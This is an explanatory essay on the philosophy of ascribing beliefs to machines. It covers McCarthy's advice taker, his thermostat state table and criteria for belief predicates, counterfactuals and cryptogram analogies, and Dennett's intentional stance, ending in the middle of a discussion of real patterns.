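# Ascribing beliefs to programs that do not manipulate sentences

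## Programs without sentences, and what it means to say that one believes something

People who work with computers often explain what a program did by mentioning what it believed. They may say that a backup did not start because the scheduler thought the job had already run, or that the heating came on because the thermostat thought the room was too cold. Ascription means assigning beliefs or goals to a system in this way, in the observer's own language. It is fairly straightforward when a program stores written statements about the world and acts on what it deduces from them, since an observer can read them in memory. Most programs store no such statements. A simple thermostat is little more than a strip of metal and a switch, and the scheduler's whole record of the job may be one bit with the value 1. Neither contains the words "too cold" or "already run", but the explanations still work,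 and engineers rely on them to find faults.

### A program that stores its beliefs as sentences

The computer scientist John McCarthy designed the standard example of a program whose beliefs are written as sentences. His *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) proposed an "advice taker", which would solve problems by manipulating sentences of a formal language. In his worked example, a man sits at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program's memory holds `at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)` and `at(car, home)`, two sentences that place the home and the airport in the same county, and the goal `want(at(I, airport))`. It also holds general rules. If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. A person can walk between two places in a walkable area, and can drive between two places in a drivable one if he is in the car and the car is at the starting point. Anyone who has gone to a place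 is at that place.

The program then deduces what to do. The home is walkable and contains both desk and car, so the man can walk from the desk to the car. The county is drivable and contains both home and airport, so he can then drive from the car to the airport. Another rule combines the two steps into a plan for getting from `at(I, desk)` to `at(I, airport)`. A last rule permits the first step of any plan that leads from the present situation to something wanted. The program uses it to deduce `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, and deducing that sentence starts the walk.

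A sentence-manipulating program stores sentences of a formal language and acts on what it infers from them. Its beliefs are easy to find and change. If `at(car, home)` is deleted, the plan no longer follows. McCarthy wanted users to be able to improve the program's behaviour just by telling it things, with hardly any knowledge of how it worked inside. The beliefs are also easy to dispute. In the discussion printed with the paper, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that "at" does not obey the chaining rule. If "at" means something like "in the immediate neighbourhood of", the rule would put everything in the neighbourhood of everything else. He could single out that belief because it was written as a separate premise.

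The advice taker was a proposal, and McCarthy had not yet begun to program it.

### Programs whose information lies only in their state

Chess programs can choose moves without manipulating sentences. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon suggested that a machine could choose its moves by scoring the positions they lead to. His formula, which the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces, multiplies the difference in the number of each type of piece by a fixed weight: 200 for a king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn. It also makes small corrections for things like badly placed pawns. If a line of play wins a rook and loses a bishop, it adds 5 − 3 = 2 to the score, so the program will choose it, other things equal, over a line that leaves the pieces level. A spectator may well say that the program thinks a rook is worth more than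 a bishop, but nothing in the machine has that meaning on its own, including the weights 5 and 3 and the instructions that multiply and add.

Weights like these can change with experience. McCarthy mentioned a checkers program by Arthur Samuel that improved its own weights as it played, so a spectator would have had to credit it with new opinions although nobody had added or removed a sentence. He thought such methods would not get far. He wrote that no existing or proposed scheme could discover something as abstract as the principle of the opposition in checkers, and that he knew of no way to express abstractions except in language. Game programs have since become much stronger while moving further from language. In 2020 the developers of the chess program Stockfish added a neural network that scores positions from basic inputs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the older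 formula as a combination of chess concepts that experts had written by hand. The developers deleted that formula in August 2023, when it was about 250 rating points weaker than the network, according to the project's wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a post on the chess site Lichess.

McCarthy himself allowed for programs that use no sentences. In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1988) he ranked programs by how much they use logic. The highest level, which nobody had reached, was a store of general facts that any program could draw on. Next came programs that perform logical deduction within a narrow domain, then programs that store sentences but process them by improvised rules. At the lowest level, "A machine may use no logical sentences", and all its beliefs are implicit in its state. He first put quotation marks around "beliefs", then proposed to remove these "sanitary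 quotes" because it is often appropriate to ascribe beliefs and goals to such a program. Doing so may convey what the designers intended and how the machine will probably behave more readily than a physical description would.

The state of a program is everything inside it at a given moment that affects what it will do next. An input is whatever reaches it from outside, an output is whatever it sends out, and the present state and new input together determine the transition to the next state. A simple example is the thermostat in McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), which turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. With the dial at 70°F, a reading is low (69° or less), middle, or high (71° or more). The thermostat's next action depends on the last reading and on whether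 the heat is on, which gives four possible states.

| State | Output | Next state after a low reading | Next state after a middle reading | Next state after a high reading | Belief an observer ascribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low reading, heat on | on | A | B | D | "The room is too cold" |
| B: middle reading, heat on | on | A | B | D | "The room is OK" |
| C: middle reading, heat off | off | A | C | D | "The room is OK" |
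| D: high reading, heat off | off | A | C | D | "The room is too hot" |

At 70° the heat may be on or off, because the machine's state depends on earlier temperatures. If the room has been warming up from 68°, the machine is in state B and the furnace is on. If the room has been cooling down from 72°, the machine is in state C and the furnace is off.

The last column of the table shows the belief ascribed to each state. McCarthy allowed this thermostat only three beliefs and assigned them to its states "in the obvious way". States B and C both get the belief that the room is OK, which fits his remark that the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on. An observer who knows only that the thermostat has this belief can predict that it will not switch anything at the moment, but cannot tell whether the furnace is running.

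### Belief, desire and knowledge

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than ordinary speakers do, without implying faith or doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it as roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. That "something" is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. Belief is one of many propositional attitudes, or stances towards a proposition. Others, such as hope, fear, doubt and intention, can be directed at the same proposition.

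Desire is the attitude that most needs separating from belief, because explanations of action usually call on both. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. Without both the belief and the desire, the walk makes no sense. The usual way to tell the two apart is by what has gone wrong when they fail to match the world. If there is no beer, Sydney's belief is mistaken, while her desire is only unsatisfied. McCarthy ascribed to the thermostat the goal "The room should be ok". In state A the ascribed belief has to fit the room, while the furnace has to change the room until it fits the goal. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows how important the difference can be. An AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different condition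 from one that has the war as its aim, though the proposition is the same.

Knowledge is traditionally analyzed as justified true belief, and although philosophers have amended that analysis many times, nearly all of them agree that nobody can know something false. Beliefs can be false, and much of the usefulness of ascribing them to machines comes from cases where they are. McCarthy's *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn the owner not to put the control on a radiator because it will "think" the entire room is hot and lower the blanket's temperature, making the bed too cold. The control is working perfectly, but it is in the state that normally goes with a hot room when the room is not hot. McCarthy also imagines a customer at a cash machine who complains that it thinks his account is short because it does not yet know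 about the deposit he made that morning. The complaint ascribes both a false belief and a lack of knowledge to the machine, and the customer can conclude from it that he should try again later.

Belief can come in degrees. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1, so someone with credence 0.25 that it will rain gives rain one chance in four. Philosophers also distinguish active attitudes from standing ones, which a person has even when not thinking about them, as people believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the active attitudes would lie in the activations, the numbers that change with each input, and the standing ones in the weights. Similarly, the thermostat's ascribed belief about the room can change with every reading, while the chess program's preference for rooks persists in its weights between games.

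### Whose sentence it is

Ascribing a belief to a machine does not require the machine to contain the sentence that the observer uses. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy pointed out that when an observer ascribes "The room is too cold" to the thermostat, the structure of the sentence is "a part of our language, not its". State A has no parts that match the sentence's subject, its predicate or the comparative idea of too much cold, and the thermostat need not understand what "too cold" means. McCarthy added that the observer picks the language for convenience and could write in English while using French sentences to specify the beliefs. People already do something like this with animals. As McCarthy noted, someone who says that the dog wants to go out does not claim that the dog can put together the thought "I want to go out".

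A program's state can even carry specific information that no part of the program records. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes a circuit fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, the information that the power supply is OK is present in the system, because the program could not have got that far otherwise. The program's position in its instructions carries this information, though no item in memory does. Programmers routinely rely on information carried this way.

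### Three questions about any ascription

An observer must first decide which beliefs go with which states. McCarthy mentioned an alternative to the beliefs in the thermostat's column, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He could not say which version was better in general, but he preferred the richer one when allowing for errors in the thermometer. A machine with four states already leaves a choice, and a program with millions of states will leave a great many, so the observer needs a method for choosing. McCarthy defined a predicate that pairs states with sentences and then set conditions that a good pairing has to meet.

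Assigning any beliefs at all then needs a justification. Cummins discussed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story about a chess program designer who says of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board, but nothing in the rival program stated such a policy. Cummins denied that the program would believe anything simply by executing an instruction to bring the queen out. A rubber band stretches when pulled without believing that it should. He held that belief requires a representation inside the system that can serve as a premise in reasoning and can be assessed against evidence. The advice taker's sentences would meet at least the first of these conditions. The thermostat does no reasoning, so by Cummins's standard it has no beliefs.

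According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would not say that any existing chess computer literally believes it should get its queen out early. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report that the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on theories that equate belief with dispositions to behave, or else in a derivative sense of the word. They think large language models make this consensus harder to defend. McCarthy compared refusing to ascribe beliefs to simple machines to leaving 0 and 1 out of the number system because nobody needs numbers to count an empty set or a single thing. His comparison is a good reason to let a theory of belief cover trivial cases if it covers the interesting ones, but it assumes that thermostats and people lie on one scale, which his opponents deny. Dennett defends such ascriptions on the grounds that they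 predict behaviour well, while Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which a thermostat can have whether or not it has a mind.

In the advice taker, a change of belief is visible because a new sentence appears in memory, and it can be traced through the rules of inference. In the thermostat only the state changes, and the beliefs follow from the column the observer has written beside the states. An error in that column may therefore show up only when the machine runs. Suppose an observer swapped two entries, giving "too hot" to state A and "too cold" to state D. Every state would still have a belief, and no state would have contradictory ones. But as the room warmed from 68° to 72°, the ascribed belief would pass from "too hot" through "OK" to "too cold", contrary to the thermometer readings. With the original column, the beliefs change as a sensible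 person's would on reading the same thermometer. The thermostat has four states and three kinds of reading, so anyone can check all twelve transitions. A program with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than anyone could list, so checking an ascription there takes a general argument.

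## McCarthy's method: assigning sentences to states

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, which contains the thermostat example, McCarthy proposed a general method for deciding what a program believes. He wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand how the machine works, explain or predict what it does, or repair it. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate by this standard but hardly useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without them. McCarthy thought ascription was most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. He suspected that it is never logically required, even for people.

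Ascribing a belief to a machine conveys information about its state only if the ascription rules out some states the machine might have been in. For example, an engineer who is told "The scheduler thinks the job has already run" learns that the scheduler is not in the state it was in this morning, before the job was due.

### Why ascribe beliefs to a program whose listing we have

An engineer with the complete listing of a program could in principle predict everything it does by simulating it together with its surroundings, without using the word "belief". McCarthy gave six reasons for using the word anyway. The listing does not show which state the program is in at a given moment, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what an observer can find out about that state. A simulation might also run a billion times too slowly, or the engineer might lack the facts about the surroundings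 needed to run it, while a person can often work out the effects of a belief without a computer. Ascribing beliefs can also support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.

His other reasons were more practical. The beliefs may be easier to understand than the code. They are also likely to be close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. Someone can diagnose a fault as a false belief, then read only enough of the code to find how the program represents that belief and what caused it. Describing how two programs differ in their beliefs may also be the best way to express the difference between them.

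All six reasons come from the limits of the observer, but McCarthy argued that even an observer with complete knowledge of the physics would need to ascribe beliefs. His thought experiment concerned robots living inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which an "off" cell turns on when exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "on" cell stays on when two or three are. The robots could know these rules and the starting state of their whole world, but they could not simulate it fast enough to predict each other. If a fast method of prediction worked for every arrangement of cells, someone could build a robot that used it to predict its own next action and then did something else. McCarthy concluded that a robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots to compete or cooperate with them successfully, though he admitted that he had no idea how to prove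 this last step. The argument shows that complete knowledge of the physics is not enough for prediction, but it does not show that beliefs are the best substitute.

McCarthy also noted that descriptions of people in terms of beliefs and goals always leave something out, and cannot fully predict behaviour even if the underlying processes are deterministic. This makes them unlike the other levels at which engineers describe computers. A programmer, for example, can ignore the transistors because the values of the program's variables fully determine what happens next.

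### From one machine to all machines

McCarthy represents belief with a predicate B(s,p), which is true when the machine believes sentence p in state s. The observer chooses the language of these sentences. Bel(s) is the set of all sentences the machine believes in state s. For the four-state thermostat, B(A, "The room is too cold") is true, and Bel(A) contains only that sentence.

An engineer who knows how a machine works can write out such a predicate directly, as in the last column of the thermostat's table. McCarthy called this a first-order structural definition. It is structural because it refers to the machine's state, whereas a behavioural definition refers to what the machine does or would do. He distrusted behavioural definitions because one mental quality can stop another from showing. His example was that he might think someone is thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

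The thermostat's column cannot be used for any other machine. A general first-order definition would be one predicate B(W,M,s,p), giving the beliefs of any machine M in any world W. McCarthy did not see how to write one and thought it impossible, though he gave no proof. The scheduler illustrates the difficulty. One programmer may use the bit value 1 for a job that has run, and another for a job that is still waiting. The bit alone does not determine what either program believes. An observer has to look at how the rest of the program sets and uses the bit, which means judging many possible beliefs together.

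McCarthy's solution was a second-order definition, which uses a predicate that applies to other predicates. He wrote β(W,M,B) for the claim that B, a first-order predicate of states and sentences, is a "good" notion of belief for machine M in world W. "Good" means that B gives the machine the beliefs we would expect it to have, which may well be false. In general, he wrote, such a definition "gives criteria for criticizing an ascription of a quality to a system". It does not guarantee that any B will meet the criteria, or that only one will.

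This was also McCarthy's reply to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who had argued that nobody could define an artificial man's mental qualities in physical terms, even knowing every detail of its construction. He thought Davidson had shown that mental qualities lack first-order definitions, but did not think the arguments applied to second-order ones.

McCarthy's *Ascriptionism* (1983), a set of unfinished notes, defends the approach by looking at how people learn to ascribe beliefs. A young child can say, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand," without having learned a rule of the form "X believes Y if and only if...". Nobody could extract such a rule from what the child says, since some cases would puzzle the child. McCarthy compared the child's use of belief to a physicist's use of entropy or momentum, which nobody observes directly but which help make sense of what people do observe.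 He concluded that research should concentrate on central cases, where almost everyone agrees, and that looking for the exact boundary of belief was mostly pedantry.

### The criteria for a good belief predicate

One criterion is that Bel(s) should contain "sufficiently 'obvious'" consequences of some of its members. If the scheduler believes that the backup has run and that every job that has run is in the log, it should also believe that the backup is in the log. Without the restriction to obvious consequences, anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem.

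Beliefs should also change reasonably as the state changes. A new belief should be a logical or plausible consequence of old ones, or come from outside as a message or an observation. Bel(s) should not change too rapidly.

The ascribed beliefs should be as consistent as possible. In logic a set of sentences is either consistent or not, but McCarthy thought observers would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as they do to people. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* mentions a possible case, in which American Express billed one of McCarthy's colleagues twice for one flight and then sent him both apologies and threats to close his account. McCarthy was tempted to call the billing system confused, but he found the example doubtful because the letters had come over a period of months.

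Some of the machine's beliefs, those of the form "It would be good if...", can serve as goals. An observer can then require the machine to be somewhat rational, meaning that it does what it believes will achieve its goals. A predicate is better the more of the machine's behaviour it explains in this way. If the machine makes assertions, these should be among its beliefs, unless the observer is also ascribing a goal that involves lying.

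An observer will sometimes want to ascribe introspective beliefs to a program, such as the belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston, but few programs call for them. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, pointed out that Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, used a language that could not express the fact that it was a chess program, and that it considered more irrelevant moves than a human does.

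The final criterion is economy. The fewer beliefs a predicate ascribes, and the less they change from state to state, the better, provided that it still accounts for the machine's behaviour and its changes of state. McCarthy gave one case exactly. Suppose that B2 ascribes every belief that B1 does, and some more besides:

∀s,p (B1(s,p) ⊃ B2(s,p)), but not conversely.

If B1 accounts for all the outputs and state changes that B2 does, an observer should prefer B1. Under this rule, the best predicate for a stone ascribes no beliefs, because a stone has no behaviour to account for. McCarthy also preferred a predicate that fits a whole family of machines to one that fits a single machine.

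These criteria apply to whole sets of beliefs. For a single belief, McCarthy added that a machine definitely believes p in state s if B(s,p) is true for every reasonably good predicate B.

### The thermostat and the heating fault

McCarthy defended the claim that a thermostat has beliefs "partly as a provocation" to people who regarded talk of machine beliefs as sloppy thinking. The philosopher John Searle called the claim his all-time favourite exaggeration on behalf of computers, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints.

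The thermostat meets most of the criteria easily because it is so simple. McCarthy assigns each state one of three sentences, so no state has contradictory beliefs. The beliefs come from observation, since they change when the thermometer reading does. Together with the goal "The room should be ok", they explain why the thermostat starts the furnace when it believes the room is too cold and stops it when it believes the room is too hot. It sends only commands, so there are no assertions to compare with its beliefs. It does not reason, and none of its three sentences follows from another, so the requirement about obvious consequences does not apply. The economy criterion excludes any further beliefs, including beliefs about its own beliefs or about who won the battle of Waterloo.

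McCarthy saw only a "modest intellectual benefit" in ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat. The benefit is greater for thermostats in general, because the mechanisms that measure and represent the temperature vary more than the beliefs do. One thermostat may use a bending strip of metal and another an electronic sensor, but the same three sentences describe the beliefs of both.

A thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut is a harder case. It still responds to the temperature but no longer affects the room, so the link between its beliefs and its goal is broken. McCarthy still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this could help someone repair it. He justified this on the grounds that people may describe the object as a broken temperature control system as well as a collection of parts. The beliefs ascribed to it therefore depend partly on what the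 observer thinks the machine is for, which can't be determined from a list of its parts.

McCarthy describes a real fault in his own house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each area, and another thermostat controlled the furnace that heated the water. When it became too hot upstairs, the two obvious explanations were that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact, neither thermostat was mistaken, and a controller had tried to turn off the flow of water but could not because a valve was stuck.

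The two suspected false beliefs would have required repairs in different places, and ruling them out left the possibility that something had failed to carry out a command. McCarthy also saw no reason to ascribe to the heating system the knowledge that it could not turn off the water, since it neither reported the failure nor allowed for it. The family got around the problem by turning everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both areas warm up together. The system could physically have done this but, as McCarthy put it, lacked the knowledge or the will.

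### Asking what a time-sharing system believes

A time-sharing system is a program that divides one computer among many users, so that each can work as if they had the machine to themselves. McCarthy chose it because such systems often ran for years with continual small changes. The people who corrected the errors often hadn't written the original program, and they might have the whole listing without understanding most of it.

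McCarthy listed four beliefs that might explain why the system will not run a user's program: that the user does not want to run, that he has just run, that he has used up his quota of computer time, or that his program needs a resource that is unavailable. He noted that people can often test such hypotheses with "surprisingly little understanding of the internal workings". For example, if a tiny program from the same user runs at once, the system probably does not believe that his quota has run out, and the missing resource becomes a more likely explanation.

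This is a stronger case for ascription than the thermostat, because the person ascribing the beliefs often has no other way to describe the machine's state. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* gives the example of an operating system that will not run a job. The programmer who wrote it might be able to translate "it thinks my account is out of money" into a statement about the computer's memory. A user usually could not, even if he programmed operating systems for a living.

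### Belief as a concept within an approximate theory

McCarthy thought that some concepts have a precise meaning only within a simplified theory, and besides second-order definition, he proposed defining concepts relative to an approximate theory. A detailed theory T describes the world by a state s, and an approximate theory T′ describes it by a simpler state s′. T′ applies only in some circumstances. When it does, some s′ corresponds to s, and certain quantities have the same value in both theories. T′ may also contain quantities that match nothing in T. Someone who looks for these in the detailed description may conclude that they do not exist, although people use them successfully within T′.

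McCarthy's main examples were counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. An observer needs them to call a machine's action deliberate, because that means the machine would have acted differently if its intentions had been different. Suppose a theory contains three quantities, x, y and z, all currently equal to 1, and a law u = f(x,y,z), with f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. Within the theory, it is true that u would be 5 if x were 2, because "if x were 2" means changing x and leaving y and z alone. As a statement about the world, this is open to dispute, because a critic could reply that changing x to 2 would also raise y to 3, so u need not be 5.

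The theory gives a definite answer because its states form a Cartesian product, the set of all combinations of values of x, y and z, so any one value can change while the others stay the same. Real machines may not have this structure, and even the thermostat does not. Three beliefs and two furnace settings make six combinations, but the thermostat has only four states. For example, no state combines the belief that the room is too hot with the furnace being on. An observer can still use a simple theory in which the thermostat's next output depends on its belief and on whether the furnace was already running. The thermostat turns the furnace on if it believes the room is too cold, turns it off if it believes the room is too hot, and leaves it alone if it believes the room is OK. If the furnace was running and the thermostat believed the room was too cold, it would have turned the furnace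 off had it believed the room was too hot, and left it running had it believed the room was OK.

*A Cartesian Product Theory of Counterfactuals* (McCarthy, 1983) gives a more familiar example, in which a skier falls. One instructor says he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees. Another says that bending them would not have helped, but that putting his weight on the downhill ski would have. After watching a videotape, they agree that the first was right. They can do so because they share a theory of skiing that treats the skier as a stick figure whose joints move independently. McCarthy contrasted this with the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which the answer depends on what happens in the possible world most like ours where the skier bends his knees. Perhaps the skier's knees are stiff from a childhood accident, and in a world without the accident he would have eaten more and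 fallen because he was too fat. McCarthy could not see how to program a robot to settle such questions.

In *Ascribing mental qualities* (1987), notes for a talk, McCarthy later called the paper's remarks on counterfactuals "insufficient" and said that the truth of counterfactuals depends on the theory as well as the state of the world. Costello and McCarthy developed the idea further in *Useful Counterfactuals*. In the published review discussion, the computer scientist Judea Pearl objected that they had not said where the Cartesian space comes from in any given case, and they agreed that their theorem left this open. The same gap affects beliefs, since the method does not specify which of a machine's beliefs can change while the others stay the same.

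### Whether the criteria leave room for rival ascriptions

McCarthy admitted that his criteria were vague and thought they should remain rather vague. A vague concept can still support definite statements. *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* gives the example of Mount Everest, which people definitely climbed in 1953, although nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to it. He thought the vagueness would be a problem if widely different predicates met the criteria equally well.

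In 2006, McCarthy let a simple thermostat have just two possible beliefs, that the room is too hot and that it is too cold. Even with only two beliefs, an observer could assign them to the thermostat's states in more than one way.

| State | Three beliefs, as in 1979 | Two beliefs, following the thermometer | Two beliefs, following the furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low reading, heat on | too cold | too cold | too cold |
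| B: middle reading, heat on | OK | none | too cold |
| C: middle reading, heat off | OK | none | too hot |
| D: high reading, heat off | too hot | too hot | too hot |

The version with two beliefs that follow the thermometer is the 1979 version without "The room is OK". It separates the same states and explains the switching about as well, so on a strict reading of the economy rule it is better. The version that follows the furnace also has only two beliefs, and they change less often. It lets an observer predict whether the furnace is on, which the 1979 version does not. But in state B it has the thermostat believe the room is too cold when the thermometer reads 70°, the temperature set on the dial. McCarthy did not say how to weigh a gain in economy against a poorer fit with observation. If all three versions count as reasonably good, the thermostat definitely believes that the room is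 too cold in state A and too hot in state D, and has no definite belief in B or C.

The three versions are still fairly similar, and McCarthy claimed only that systems of practical interest would probably not have radically different ones. He argued by analogy with cryptograms in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. A solver guesses at the cipher until a sensible message appears. The solver never proves that no other message would fit, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the cryptogram is very short. In the analogy, β corresponds to the general idea of a cipher and B to the particular cipher used.

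McCarthy's *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI* (1999) puts the threshold for English cryptograms at 21 letters, above which the solution is usually unique. Shannon's theory of secrecy explains why there is a threshold. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to match up two alphabets, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information. Because English is redundant, each letter supplies, on a common estimate, about 3.2 bits towards eliminating wrong solutions. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters, roughly in line with McCarthy's figure. The thermostat, with three kinds of reading and two outputs, is like a very short cryptogram, so we should expect some ambiguity.

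In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) wrote that machines with more than one interpretation are rare and arise only when the problem has some symmetry. He also gave two cryptograms that each have two solutions. One encodes the French sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing"). The letter m occurs only once and f does not occur, so "mort" could equally be "fort", which makes the prisoner strong. The solutions differ in only one of 30 letters, but that letter changes whether the prisoner is alive. Two belief predicates could likewise agree almost everywhere and still differ on the one belief that matters to the observer.

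A more serious weakness of the analogy is that, as McCarthy noted in the letter, Shannon's result requires a key substantially shorter than the information in the message, and a belief predicate may be a very long key. Written as a table, the predicate for a program with 300 bits of memory would have 2³⁰⁰ rows, far too many to check against the program's behaviour. The argument therefore works only for predicates that an observer can state briefly. The economy criterion helps a little, but it limits the number of beliefs and how much they change, not the length of the rule that assigns them. McCarthy had no proof of uniqueness, which he called an empirical proposition, and he acknowledged that the redundancy in a robot's dealings with the world is "much harder to quantify" than that of English. There are now proofs that many interpretations can fit one machine.

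A program like the advice taker allows a direct test of McCarthy's definition, because the program's designer already knows which sentences it stores and acts on. McCarthy hoped that a predicate ascribing exactly those sentences as beliefs would satisfy the definition. He wrote that he would be somewhat embarrassed if someone showed that an entirely different set satisfied it equally well, but he did not carry out the test himself.

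## Dennett's intentional stance, and whether ascribed beliefs are real

McCarthy began with a machine's states and asked which sentences to attach to them, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett began with someone who has to predict what a system will do next and may know nothing about its states. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) calls something an intentional system if people can at least sometimes explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Philosophers use "intentional" to mean "about something", as a belief can be about the weather, rather than "on purpose".

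### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the effects of his own move through the circuits until the machine printed a reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. From the design stance, he would ignore the physics and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works. This method fails if a part breaks, and Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

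From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational opponent. He asks which move would be best given the rules, the aims of chess and the information the machine has, and predicts that the computer will make it. The information might include facts about him, such as his inability to see four moves ahead. His prediction will be wrong if the program has a weakness he does not know about, or if he is too poor a player to find the best move. Usually he can only narrow the possibilities. Dennett later estimated that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit.

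In 1971 Dennett argued that worrying about whether a chess-playing computer really has beliefs is misplaced. Its opponent could call them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and would make the same predictions. Dennett also admitted that such predictions explain very little. If someone asks a thousand mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred will answer 35, but so would any Martians who understood the question, so we learn nothing from the result about how mathematicians work inside. A theorist who calls some internal event a "message" takes out what Dennett called a loan of intelligence, because something has to understand the message. The theorist repays the loan by showing how parts that understand nothing produce the same behavior. An engineer does this on a small scale when she diagnoses a scheduler's false belief and then finds the line of code that set the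 wrong bit.

### Working out what a system ought to believe

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the steps of the intentional stance. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. She then predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

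Dennett's main rule for beliefs is to ascribe to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Relevance matters because people ignore most of what they could find out. Someone in a room could learn the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but normally has no reason to. For desires, the observer starts with basic ones like survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. She also starts by assuming that the system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, and lowers this standard when she has to.

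This rule yields only true beliefs, so Dennett explained each false belief by a special history made up mainly of true ones. A man may believe something false because he believes, correctly, that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever and that Jones was not trying to deceive him. The error has to start somewhere, perhaps with a lie, an illusion or a lapse of memory, and ordinary reasoning then spreads it to other beliefs. A scheduler could acquire a false belief in much the same way. If it records a job as done when the job starts, and the job then crashes, it will wrongly believe that the job has run. An observer can infer this false belief from what information reached the scheduler and when.

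Dennett said the strategy works on people almost all the time, and to some extent on clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground. Some predictive success is therefore easy to get. We could even predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. Dennett did not count this as a success, because we already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs to fit.

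### What the Martian misses

By 1981 Dennett was making the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to be best interpreted as having it. This view seems to make belief depend on the observer's limitations. A good engineer can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, so a sufficiently intelligent being might be able to do the same with people.

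The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised this objection to Dennett with the example of Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians could correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, including other people's, would have had the same effect on the market, because each would have been an order for 500 shares. Dennett argued that Martians who did not see this would have missed a real pattern in the world.

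He also imagined a prediction contest. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and an Earthling and a Martian hear her say that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within an hour carrying two people, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating many other events, such as the car slowing down at an intersection five miles away and so avoiding a collision. To the Martian, the Earthling's success looks like magic. Dennett noticed that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against the Earthling is already treating him as having beliefs. He concluded that the Martians might fail to see people as believers but must have the concept of belief, since they would have to apply it to themselves.

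On this view, an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is a matter of fact. But Dennett thought there was often no fact about exactly what people believe when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. The stockbroker example supports the claim that physics alone leaves out a useful grouping of events. It does not show that anything in the broker's head corresponds to the belief, which Dennett treated as a separate empirical question.

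### Patterns that compress the data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern in data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, even if nobody ever finds that description. He illustrated this with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program produced all six by drawing five black bars and then adding random noise, which ranged from 1% of the dots in the clearest picture to 50% in the worst. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, so by Dennett's test a picture contains a real pattern if it can be described in fewer.

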